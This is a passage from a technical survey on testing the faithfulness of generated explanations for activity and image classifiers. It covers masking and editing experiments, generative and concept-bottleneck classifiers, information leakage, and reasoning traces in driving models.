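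The SHAP and Grad-CAM rankings can both beat chance if each includes some joints that matter. They cannot both be the right order of importance, although the two methods define importance differently. Masking joints by Grad-CAM's ranking hurt the classifier's performance more on the three actions tested, but Tempel and colleagues acknowledge that their masking may favour Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's results also depended on the network layer they used to compute it. For the cerebral palsy classifier, scores from one layer performed well, while scores from a layer that focuses on moments in time gave erratic results.

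A generated skeleton could also pass a similar test while being only partly faithful. Suppose it emphasised a tilted wrist and high knees, but the classifier used only the wrist. Altering both features would change the label more often than altering something at random, even though the emphasis on the knees was misleading.

### Masking, editing and a negative finding

Nishida and Ishiguro (2026) ran the most thorough tests on body movement in *Orthogonal Ensembles and Tested Explanations for Performer-Independent Body-Motion Emotion Recognition*. Their classifiers identify one of 12 acted emotions from a moving skeleton, without face or voice data. This is difficult, and their full system, which averages the outputs of eleven networks, reached an F1 score of 36.8%, where chance is 8.3%.

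Nishida and Ishiguro ranked six body parts by their importance to one of the eleven networks. They masked the parts one by one, from most to least important, and then in reverse order. F1 fell faster when the most important parts were masked first. The gap between the two F1 curves averaged 0.124 and was positive in all ten divisions of the data. They repeated the test on the full system, but shuffled body parts between clips because masking them made some of the networks collapse. The gap was smaller, at about 8 percentage points, but again positive every time.

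Nishida and Ishiguro also edited the movements themselves. Freezing the head changed 41% of the predictions, and exaggerating the arm movements changed 23.1%. These edits show that the classifier responds to motion, but they only weakly support the ranking of the parts. A part's estimated importance had a correlation of 0.49 with the disruption caused by editing it. With only six parts, a correlation that large would arise by chance about a third of the time ($p = 0.33$). They call the result suggestive.

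In another test, Nishida and Ishiguro used Laban Movement Analysis, a vocabulary for describing how people move, with features such as a bowed head or a leaning trunk. They scored the head, arms, legs and torso by how distinctive these features were for each emotion, and compared the scores with each region's importance to the classifier. The correlation was 0.50. To estimate the null value, the result to expect if there were no real relationship, they shuffled the region scores within each emotion. The average correlation after shuffling was close to zero, and fewer than one shuffle in a thousand matched the real result.

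The null comparison makes coincidence unlikely, but the correlation measures agreement with a human vocabulary, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A classifier could rely on the head for reasons that no movement analyst would recognise. Nishida and Ishiguro make a similar distinction and use the masking and the edits to support their claim about what the classifier depends on.

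Nishida and Ishiguro found no frame that stood out as important. The importance scores were spread almost evenly across frames, at 98.7% of the maximum possible entropy, and masking the highest-scoring frames first had practically the same effect as masking them last (a gap of 0.002). They caution that this does not make the order of the frames irrelevant. They describe each window as 64 frames, about half a second of a seven-second recording, but elsewhere say that training used frames sampled across the whole recording. If the networks received only half a second, the finding is less surprising, because so short a window may contain no decisive moment.

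A video explanation could easily mislead. In a generated video of a climb, the moment when a foot lands on the next step looks decisive, so a carer might assume that it triggered the label, even if the classifier weighted every frame about equally.

### Changing one thing and nothing else

An edit reveals what a classifier depends on only if the experimenter knows everything the edit changed. In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) tested whether skin colour affects classifiers that recognise actions from video. They used a simulator that renders a recorded movement on a digital body, and changed only the skin texture. Filming different people would have introduced other differences, because actors never repeat a movement exactly. The researchers also decided against generative video models, because artefacts could affect the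 label. They made 8,400 videos, combining seven skin tones, 20 actions, 10 recordings of each action, two camera positions and three backgrounds.

In one example, a classifier labelled a lighter-skinned figure "cartwheeling" and a darker-skinned figure "capoeira", although their movements were identical. A skeleton video could not have exposed the influence of skin tone, because it would have shown the same moving stick figure for both labels.

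A similar simulator could help with worn sensors. To test whether the carer's classifier relies on the tilt of the wrist, an experimenter should change the accelerometer channels together, because tilting a wrist at rest redistributes gravity between them. A 30° tilt changes a reading of $(0, 0, 9.8)$ to $(4.9, 0, 8.5)$, because $9.8 \sin 30^\circ = 4.9$ and $9.8 \cos 30^\circ \approx 8.5$. Changing only one channel, for example by setting it to zero, produces a signal that no real wrist at rest could produce, and the classifier's response to it may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

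Even a clean edit can fail to show that a feature matters if the classifier can reach the same answer using another feature. Suppose a classifier outputs "running" when either wrist acceleration or heart rate is high. If both are high, lowering either one alone leaves the label unchanged. An experimenter who changes one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters, although lowering both changes the label. Testing combinations solves the problem for two features, but 20 features have more than a million combinations, so in practice the experimenter has to choose which to try.

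### Changing the embedding

When a decoder reads the classifier's embedding, researchers can change the embedding directly and check whether the label and the artefact change together. A change in one without the other would count against faithfulness.

SEZ-HARN's matching rule makes this easy to illustrate. Take the earlier example with an embedding $f = (3, 3)$, a class vector of $(3, 4)$ for walking and one of $(5, 0)$ for lying. Now consider two changes to $f$ of equal size:

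| Embedding | Walking score | Lying score | Probability of walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 3)$ | 4.2 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| $(5, 4)$ | 6.2 | 5.0 | 0.77 |
| $(4, 1)$ | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.31 |

The change to $(5, 4)$ does not affect the decision, because both scores rise by the same amount, but the change to $(4, 1)$ reverses it. If the skeleton showed only what affects the decision, it would stay the same at $(5, 4)$ and lie down at $(4, 1)$. If it lifted its knees higher at $(5, 4)$, the extra lift would come from information that the embedding retains but the decision does not use.

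The test is easy to run because it needs no new recordings and no people. De Silva and colleagues released their code but do not report trying the test. The closest results are for images, where many of DiDAE's edits to embeddings failed to flip the label after decoding, perhaps because the change did not appear in the decoded image.

GeXSe would fail without any experiment, because no change to its decoder's embedding can affect the label.

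A decoder that used only the most probable activity would do very well on this test. Its skeleton would stay the same at $(5, 4)$ and lie down at $(4, 1)$, as required. To detect such a decoder, researchers would also need to test changes that shift the probability without changing the label, for instance from 0.77 to 0.6, and check whether the skeleton changes. The test also starts after the encoder has produced the embedding, so even if it showed that the skeleton follows the embedding perfectly, it would not show whether a tilted wrist or a regular step produced that embedding.

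### Datasets with a known rule

All these tests would be easier to interpret if we knew the correct explanation in advance. Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) built the SportBalls dataset for this purpose in *Generative Example-Based Explanations*. Each picture shows three balls, chosen from five sports, at random positions, sizes and angles on a white background. A classifier trained to detect whether a picture contains a soccer ball was right on 96.8% of test images. A counterfactual image that changes the classifier's answer from yes to no should therefore remove every soccer ball and leave the other balls unchanged.

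Vaeth and colleagues used a diffusion model steered by the classifier to generate counterfactual images, and compared them with ordinary adversarial examples. They began with four pictures, some of which had several soccer balls or one partly hidden behind another ball. Both kinds of image changed the classifier's label, but only the counterfactuals visibly replaced the soccer balls. When the researchers removed the classifier's influence as a control, the images stayed close to the originals, and the classifier's average confidence in "no soccer ball" was 51.5%, compared with 100% for the full method. The change therefore depended on the classifier's influence.

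The paper also scores each image for "fidelity" in the sense of realism, measured by the number of extra bits the diffusion model needs to encode the altered image. This score hardly separated the counterfactuals (0.3 extra bits per dimension) from the adversarial examples (0.4) on SportBalls, although it separated them clearly on photographs of faces. It does not measure whether an image reflects the recognition process.

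A more basic limitation of SportBalls is that Vaeth and colleagues know the rule that produced the labels, but not the rule that the classifier learned. A network might classify nearly all the pictures correctly by detecting a certain arrangement of black and white, such as the patches on a soccer ball. An image that turns the soccer ball into a basketball would flip that network's label too. It would look like the correct explanation, and the viewer would wrongly conclude that the network recognises soccer balls.

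Researchers come closer to knowing what a faithful explanation should mention when they train a classifier on data with a planted shortcut. In Bender and colleagues' photographs, the shortcut is a copyright tag, which researchers can add or remove to check whether the classifier relies on it before they look at any explanation. They need this check because a network may ignore a planted shortcut if something else in the pictures is easier to learn.

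Researchers could do the same for activity recognition by building two classifiers that rely on different signals. Classifier A would be trained on data in which heart rate is unrelated to the activity, so that it relies on wrist movement. Classifier B would be trained on data in which wrist movement is unrelated to the activity, so that it relies on heart rate. The researchers would lower the heart rate in test recordings to confirm that only B depends on it. They would then generate videos for both classifiers from recordings that A and B label the same way, and ask people or a trained program to identify which classifier each video came from. If neither did better than chance, the videos would contain no usable information about the difference. Better results would show only that the videos can reveal a difference this large. Real classifiers combine many weak cues, and a method that reveals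 one strong shortcut may still fail to reveal those cues.

### Turning claims into experiments

A program can test each claim in a written explanation. In Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT), Ding and colleagues edited the visual details that a model cited and checked whether its new answer and explanation fitted the edit.

An answer that stays the same after the edit counts against faithfulness. If a model explains that a light means "stop" because it is red, and still answers "stop" after the light is changed to green, the colour did not determine the answer. Passing the test is less informative, because a model that simply describes whatever is in the picture will mention the edit in its new explanation whether or not the detail affected its answer. The quality of the edits seems to be a smaller concern. Replacing the image editor changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score only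 from 0.674 to 0.657, while replacing the language model that judged the results had a much larger effect.

Kim and colleagues' system, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), tests an explanation before anyone sees it. A language model drafts an explanation of why a game-playing program acted as it did, and FAX splits the draft into separate claims. Suppose one claim is that the program made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the game and run the program again. If the program still makes the pickaxe, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim. If the test is inconclusive, FAX omits the claim or states it with uncertainty.

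The tests, which involve running the program, appear to account for most of the improvement. Over 41 scenarios, FAX scored 0.46 for faithfulness. A version in which the language model only reflected on its own draft scored 0.18, about the same as a version with no checking at all (0.17).

Kim and colleagues warn against reading 0.46 as the share of true statements. The evaluation checks five predictions drawn from the explanation itself, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy. FAX also tests only what the draft asserts, so it may not detect that an explanation omits a factor that matters. Kim and colleagues also found that on familiar tabular datasets, a language model could often predict the classifier's output from general knowledge of the task, which made an explanation look faithful when it had revealed little about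 that particular classifier.

A video contains no explicit claims. If it shows a skeleton climbing with a tilted wrist and high knees, viewers can't tell whether the knees are part of the explanation or just part of drawing a person. Before anyone could apply EDCT or FAX, the system's designers would have to specify which visible features count as claims, for example by declaring that red marks the joints that affected the label. Otherwise, researchers could ask viewers what they think mattered and test the most common answers. This would assess the message people take from the video, which may differ from the one its designers intended.

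The experimenter would next turn each claim into a change to the sensor readings. A claim about the wrist becomes a rotation of the signal, as in the 30° example. A claim about the knees is harder to convert, because the man's only sensor is on his wrist. His steps appear in its signal as a regular oscillation of about two cycles a second, so the experimenter could remove that oscillation without changing the tilt. If the label stayed "ascending stairs", a viewer who thought the steps were essential to it would be wrong.

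Ding and colleagues note that extending their method to video would require making edits over time and checking that they persist. In sensor data, an edit that lasts for only part of the window could create a sudden jump, and the classifier might respond to that jump. A program that extracted the claims from the video could also make mistakes.

### A round trip from skeleton to sensor

In activity systems, a program could also test an explanation by calculating the readings a sensor would have recorded if a person had moved like the generated skeleton, then giving those readings to the original classifier. If the skeleton came with the label "ascending stairs" but the classifier labelled the calculated readings "lying down", the explanation would contradict the classifier's decision.

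The conversion is feasible in principle. IMUTube, a system that makes training data for activity classifiers from ordinary videos, estimates the positions of people's joints and computes virtual sensor signals from them. If $p_t$ is the position of the wrist in frame $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between frames, $g$ is the downward pull of gravity and $R_t$ is the orientation of the sensor, the virtual accelerometer reading is approximately

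$$a_t = R_t^{\top}\left(\frac{p_{t+1} - 2p_t + p_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2} - g\right).$$

The fraction estimates acceleration from three successive positions, and it magnifies small errors. At 24 frames a second, a wrist that is 1 cm out of place in one frame produces a false acceleration of $2 \times 0.01 \times 24^2 \approx 11.5$ m/s² in that frame, more than the acceleration due to gravity. The orientation $R_t$ is also difficult to recover, because a stick figure's forearm is a line from elbow to wrist and does not show how far the arm has rotated about its own length. That rotation affects how gravity is divided among the channels, so the conversion may have to use a made-up value for the tilt that the classifier relies on.

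The conversion could therefore cause a failed round trip. Converting recordings of real people as well would help identify the cause. If the classifier recognised 90% of real climbs after conversion but only 50% of generated ones, the generated skeletons would be the likelier cause. The test also needs adjusting for SEZ-HARN, because its skeleton for an unseen activity is supposed to resemble a seen one. If the classifier labelled a skeleton for "ascending stairs" as "walking", the skeleton would fail the test even though it did what De Silva and colleagues intended.

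Neither GeXSe nor SEZ-HARN seems to have undergone this test, although someone may have tried a round trip on another system.

This test would measure whether the skeleton agrees with the label, much as SEZ-HARN's alignment scores do, but it would use the classifier to check the agreement. A good result would not show that the skeleton reflects how the classifier reached that label, because a stock recording of someone climbing would also pass if the classifier recognised ordinary climbs.

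Classifiers A and B are a clearer example. A generated runner produces vigorous virtual wrist readings, and A labels them "running". B needs a heart rate, which a skeleton does not have, so the experimenter would have to reuse the original value of 155. B would then output "running" for any skeleton, even one lying still.

The experimenter would learn more from the round trip by editing the skeleton before converting it. Freezing the runner's arms would change A's label but not B's, a difference the original video could not show. But this knowledge would come from the experiment on the classifier, and a stock skeleton would have worked as well as the generated one.

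## Classifiers that decide from what they generate

Neither SEZ-HARN nor GeXSe uses its artefact to compute the label. Both systems have the same layout:

$$\text{label} \longleftarrow \text{sensor readings} \longrightarrow \text{artefact}$$

The decision tie puts the same three parts in a chain:

$$\text{sensor readings} \longrightarrow \text{artefact} \longrightarrow \text{label}$$

When a classifier decides from an artefact it generates, anyone who replaces that artefact with a fake also changes the basis for the decision. Generative classifiers come close to this design, and bottleneck models follow it more strictly.

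### Choosing the class that fits best

An ordinary classifier learns to go straight from an input $x$ to the probability of each class $y$. A generative classifier learns what inputs of each class usually look like, $p(x \mid y)$, and then uses Bayes' rule to choose

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\ \big[\log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y)\big],$$

where $p(y)$ is how common the class is.

Suppose a window from the man's wrist sensor is reduced to two numbers between 0 and 1, the tilt of his wrist and the vigour of his steps. On the staircase they are $(0.6, 0.9)$. The system has a generator for each activity, which produces the closest match it can. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, then $\log p(x \mid y)$ is the squared error divided by $-0.08$, plus a constant shared by both activities. Suppose also that the man sits nine times as often as he climbs.

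| | Ascending stairs | Sitting |
|---|---|---|
| Closest reconstruction | (0.7, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.1) |
| Squared error | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| $\log p(x \mid y)$, without the constant | −0.25 | −8.00 |
| $\log p(y)$ | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| Total | −2.55 | −8.11 |

The label is "ascending stairs", although sitting is much more common. The reconstructions are literally the evidence for this decision, because the program cannot compute the totals without them. One can divide the evidence between the two features. The tilt favours sitting by 0.125 and the steps favour climbing by 7.875.

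The classifier uses the readings twice, first to find the reconstructions and then to compare with them, so it does not quite fit the chain. A carer would need to see both reconstructions next to the readings, because the winning reconstruction alone leaves out half of the evidence.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a classifier of this kind for handwritten digits and called the approach analysis by synthesis. Each digit has its own variational autoencoder, which includes a generator $G_y$ that draws images from a short code $z$. To classify an image, the program looks for the code that gives the best score for each digit:

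$$\ell_y(x) = \max_z\ \Big[-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert G_y(z) - x\rVert^2 - D(z)\Big] + C.$$

The penalty $D(z)$ is larger for unusual codes, and $C$ is a constant. The search tries 8,000 random codes for each digit and improves the best one in 50 steps. An autoencoder also has an encoder that could produce a code without a search, but Schott and colleagues did not use it for classification because adversarial examples can fool an encoder, just as they can any other network.

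The squared error also limits how much a small change in the input can affect the scores. In the staircase example, moving the readings by a distance of 0.1 can lower the score for climbing by at most 0.48 and raise the score for sitting by at most 1.88. Climbing leads by more than 5, so the label cannot change. When Schott and colleagues attacked their classifier, most of the altered digits that changed the label had moved visibly towards the other digit. Attacks on ordinary classifiers usually find changes that nobody can see.

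### From digits to photographs

For photographs, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned existing diffusion models into classifiers without further training. They add noise $\epsilon$ to the photograph, ask the model to predict that noise given each class $c$ in turn, and choose the class with the smallest average error:

$$\hat c = \arg\min_c\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\rVert^2.$$

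The error varies greatly from one sample of noise to another, so the method uses the same samples for every class and compares the differences in error. With a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, it classified 79.1% of photographs correctly.

Such a classifier is slow because it has to test every class many times. For a dataset of pets, the program tries each class 25 times, keeps the best five, and tries those another 225 times each, which takes 18 seconds per image. Even with pruning, classifying one ImageNet photograph among 1,000 possible classes took about 1,000 seconds using Stable Diffusion. *BiGain* (2026), a method for compressing diffusion models, still uses this pruning when it uses them as classifiers.

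*Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* (Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk, 2026) uses a generator that builds an image from 256 pieces, called tokens, predicting each from the ones before it. A single pass gives the log-likelihood of a whole image for one class and one order of tokens, and averaging over 20 random orders improves accuracy considerably. On a sample of 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the paper's largest model reached 81.3% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for a diffusion classifier of similar size and 82.7% for DINOv2, a leading conventional network. The new classifier was up to 25 times as fast as the diffusion classifier.

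### What the likelihood hides

Neither of these photograph classifiers produces a reconstruction that a person could inspect. The diffusion classifier bases its decision on hundreds of noise-prediction errors, and the token classifier on 256 probabilities for each order. The same models could be used to generate pictures, but those pictures would play no part in the decision.

Even when the classifier uses a reconstruction, a viewer cannot see how much weight each feature had. In the staircase example, both features had a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose instead that everyone in the training data gripped the handrail in the same way, so the tilt had a standard deviation of only 0.05, while the vigour of their steps had one of 0.5. Typical readings for tilt and vigour are $(0.7, 0.8)$ when climbing and $(0.2, 0.1)$ when sitting. The man sits down with his hand on the arm of a chair, giving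 $(0.7, 0)$. The missing steps add a penalty of only $0.8^2/0.5 = 1.28$ to "ascending stairs", while the tilted wrist adds $0.5^2/0.005 = 50$ to "sitting", so the classifier chooses "ascending stairs". The reconstruction shows someone climbing energetically, and a viewer cannot tell from it that the steps hardly affected the decision.

Small differences can also add up, as they do in adversarial examples. If each of the 196,608 numbers in a colour photograph favoured one class by 0.00005, the total would be 9.8, which makes that class about 18,000 times more likely even though the two reconstructions could look identical.

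Sudakov and colleagues show part of the evidence in a heatmap of how much more probable each token is under the correct class than under a wrong one. The differences for all tokens add up to the classifier's actual preference between the two classes for the orders used, which is a stronger link to the decision than most attribution maps have. However, the heatmap sets negative values to zero. If three tokens contribute $+2$, $+1$ and $-4$, the wrong class wins by 1, but the map shows only the two tokens that favour the correct class. This may partly explain why, as they report, the maps often highlight the correct object even when the classifier chose another class.

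The map also depends on token order. A late token is easy to guess from its neighbours under any class, so it provides little evidence. The same patch of fur could therefore score highly in one order and near zero in another. Averaging over orders makes the object's shape clearer, but the scores still measure what each token adds to the tokens before it.

### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

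A plausible artefact would at least be right more often if generative classifiers relied less on misleading features. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares them with ordinary classifiers on five datasets in which some feature predicts the label poorly outside the training data. In Waterbirds, for instance, water birds usually appear in front of water. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary test data and on harder test data, which is either the group of examples the classifier handles worst or data from new places or times.

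| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Generative classifier | Ordinary, harder test | Generative, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (text) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did better on every harder test, although on CelebA an ordinary classifier trained on rebalanced data came within half a point. On CivilComments, however, the generative classifier lost almost 11 points on ordinary data.

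Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the advantage to the training objective. Once an ordinary classifier gets most examples right using the background, its loss on them is close to zero, so it learns little more from them. A generative classifier has to model the bird as well, because the bird is part of the image.

The advantage is not universal. On Camelyon's harder test, Sudakov and colleagues found almost no difference between a diffusion classifier (58.6%) and an ordinary one (58.1%), and with larger models the diffusion classifier was slightly worse. Their own token-based classifier scored 78.3% and 76.3% at the two model sizes, so the choice of generative model evidently matters a great deal.

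Li, Kumar and Pathak also studied artificial data with a genuine feature and a shortcut that is right 90% of the time. When the genuine feature was very consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.15, a simple generative classifier barely used the shortcut. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one on both tests. They conclude that generative classifiers rely more on features that vary little within a class. The handrail is such a feature. If everyone in the training data tilted the wrist the same way, a generative classifier would be likely to rely on the tilt.

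Avoiding shortcuts is different from being faithful, because a faithful explanation of a classifier that uses a shortcut would show the shortcut.

### Deciding from named concepts

Bottleneck models follow the chain more closely, because they do not go back to the input for a second comparison. In concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a first stage predicts named concepts from the input and a second computes the label from those concepts alone. X-CHAR (2023) uses sub-activities, such as opening a fridge, as its concepts, so its explanation is a list of sub-activities rather than a synthesised scene.

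A carer who thinks the man never opened the fridge can change that entry and see what the second stage would then output. The result is reliable if the entry represents only what its name describes. Leakage occurs when intermediate values carry information beyond their human-readable meaning.

Suppose a model gives "opening a fridge" a probability of 0.91 whenever the man is making breakfast and 0.93 whenever he is cleaning up. The second stage can separate the two activities by checking whether the value is above 0.92. To the carer, both values mean he almost certainly opened the fridge. If she corrects the entry to 1, the label may become "cleaning up" because 1 is above 0.92, even if opening a fridge is no more typical of cleaning up than of making breakfast.

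Training both stages together encourages such codes, because any code that improves label prediction lowers the loss. Training the first stage only on the correct concepts removes that incentive, but the second stage can still use accidental differences in the concept values.

Rounding every concept to yes or no would remove the code in the example, but it would also discard real uncertainty, because 0.55 and 0.95 mean different things. To measure leakage more precisely, researchers could collect windows whose rounded concepts are identical and train a small classifier to predict the activity from the decimals. If two activities were equally common among those windows and the small classifier was right 90% of the time, the decimals would carry information about the activity. The researchers would then need to check how much of that information reflected real uncertainty about the concepts.

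### A code hidden in the joints

A skeleton can leak far more information than a short list of concepts. Twelve joints with two coordinates each, over 24 frames, make 576 numbers. By moving each number 1 mm in one direction or the other, the first network could encode 576 yes-or-no answers, and it would need only four to name one of 12 activities. The carer would see a man climbing stairs, while the second network could read the label from the position of his left ankle in two frames.

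Adding random noise to the joints before classification seems an obvious remedy, but the code can survive it through repetition. Suppose the first network shifts all 576 numbers by $+1$ mm for one activity and $-1$ mm for another, relative to positions that the second network can predict. The program then adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 mm to each number. Averaging the shifts reduces the noise to

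$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{576}} \approx 0.42\ \text{mm},$$

so the second network could still distinguish the activities about 99% of the time. The noise would make the skeleton tremble visibly without protecting the explanation.

It is safer to train the two networks separately. The first would learn only to reproduce recorded movement from sensor readings, and the second to label recorded skeletons, so training would not reward either network for using a code. This requires sensor readings and movements recorded from the same people, which UTD-MHAD provides and collections of online videos do not. The system would probably lose some accuracy, because the first network's training would not reward it for preserving details that help with the label but barely affect the movement.

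Separate training would still leave the first step unexplained, because that network could turn a tilted wrist into a textbook climb.

### Counterfactuals from the classifier's own boundary

Another line of work keeps the label in the embedding and uses the classifier's decision rule to choose what the decoder generates. *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)* (2024) presents a self-explainable model that provides counterfactual explanations. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the model as a combination of a conditional variational autoencoder and a Gaussian discriminant classifier.

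Gaussian discriminant analysis treats each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points, so the boundary between two classes follows from a formula. Suppose two equally common classes have round clouds of the same size, centred on $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$. The boundary is the line where the first coordinate equals 2. An embedding of $(1, 3)$ belongs to the first class, and the shortest way into the second is to increase the first coordinate past 2. The second coordinate doesn't affect the decision, so it can stay at 3. A decoder can then turn the new point into a counterfactual image.

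Chowdhury and colleagues' Mirror-CFE does something similar for an existing classifier, without retraining it. For every point on the path across the boundary, they can calculate the confidence the classifier should have, and they compare this with its actual confidence on the finished picture. On three datasets of small images, the two differed by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points on average.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Chowdhury and colleagues trained the generator to produce it. The first pictures past the boundary often had the intended confidence for the wrong reason. Chowdhury and colleagues describe these pictures as adversarial for most of the clothing examples they show and for a blood cell. Pictures further along the path showed more visible changes.

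Mirror-CFE also shows how information can bypass an embedding. Larger images came out blurry when the generator had only the embedding, so the researchers sharpened them with skip connections, which pass details of the original photograph directly from the classifier's earlier layers to the generator. In a test on faces, when these details were not adjusted to the new embedding, the generator practically copied the original, and only 3% of the pictures received the target label. When a module edited the details to match the new embedding, 94% did. Adding such connections to a skeleton bottleneck would likewise let information reach the generator without passing through the skeleton.

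In both methods, the classifier computes its label from the embedding and the picture comes afterwards, so they belong with the embedding tie.

### Overwriting the explanation

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) study driving systems that take in camera images, write out a reasoning trace, and then output a path for the car. They call a trace mechanistically faithful if the images can affect the path only through the trace. To meet this requirement, a car must turn right if someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the trace, even though the images still suggest staying in lane.

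For a skeleton $s$, readings $x$ and label $y$, the same requirement is

$$p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(s = s'),\, x) = p(y \mid s'),$$

where $\mathrm{do}(s = s')$ means replacing the skeleton with $s'$ whatever the readings were. An experimenter could keep the readings from a climb, insert a skeleton lying down, and check that the label becomes "lying". SEZ-HARN and GeXSe would both fail. A skeleton bottleneck would pass by design, even if it hid a code in the joints. Mediation guarantees that the label depends on the skeleton, but the part it depends on may be invisible.

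Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions generally impractical to optimise directly. Instead, they trained a critic to judge whether the parts of a trace are consistent with the scene, with each other and with the path, and rewarded the driving system for consistency. They state that consistency is necessary for mediation but not sufficient, because a system can write a consistent trace and still compute the path without using it. Their systems could do this, since the path can depend directly on the images.

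On recordings from Germany, 61.4% of the traces were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4% for a system rewarded only for accurate driving. The average error in the path was about 4% larger. The language model Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the consistency, so the reward and the test shared any biases Gemini has.

They also edited hazards, such as a falling cyclist, into 66 scenes and checked whether both the reasoning and the path responded appropriately. Their system succeeded in 7.6% of cases and the best competitor in 4.6%, a difference of about two scenes. Editing the images does not test mediation either, because a hazard could affect the reasoning and the path separately and both would still look right.

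### What a chain would cost

The loss in accuracy can be small, like the 1.4-point gap between Sudakov and colleagues' classifier and DINOv2, or as large as the loss on CivilComments. The computation required is the more general obstacle. Li, Kumar and Pathak say that generative classifiers, especially diffusion models, currently take an impractical amount of computation to run, and Sudakov and colleagues still list computation as a key limitation of their faster method.

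Computation would be less of a problem for activity recognition, which has few classes. With 20 passes through the network per class, recognizing 1,000 kinds of object requires 20,000 passes, but recognizing 12 activities requires only 240. That might still be too many for a wrist-worn device. Sudakov and colleagues suggest training a fast ordinary network to imitate a generative classifier. This would save computation, but the fast network would compute its labels without the likelihoods, so its decisions would no longer be tied to what the generative classifier generates.

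Some systems already recognise movement in stages. For example, Tempel and colleagues' classifier for infants takes body points that software has tracked in videos, so its label depends on a moving skeleton that people can watch. However, the software only estimates that skeleton from the video, which the carer does not have.

For worn sensors, the closest example among the systems that Kundu and colleagues class as intrinsically explainable is X-CHAR, which decides from sub-activities rather than from a generated movement. The parts for a skeleton version exist, since IMUNet estimates movement from inertial data and EfficientGCN recognises actions from skeletons. Someone may already have joined two such networks, but with a single wrist sensor, the first would have to generate most of the body without direct measurements, and the second would then classify it.
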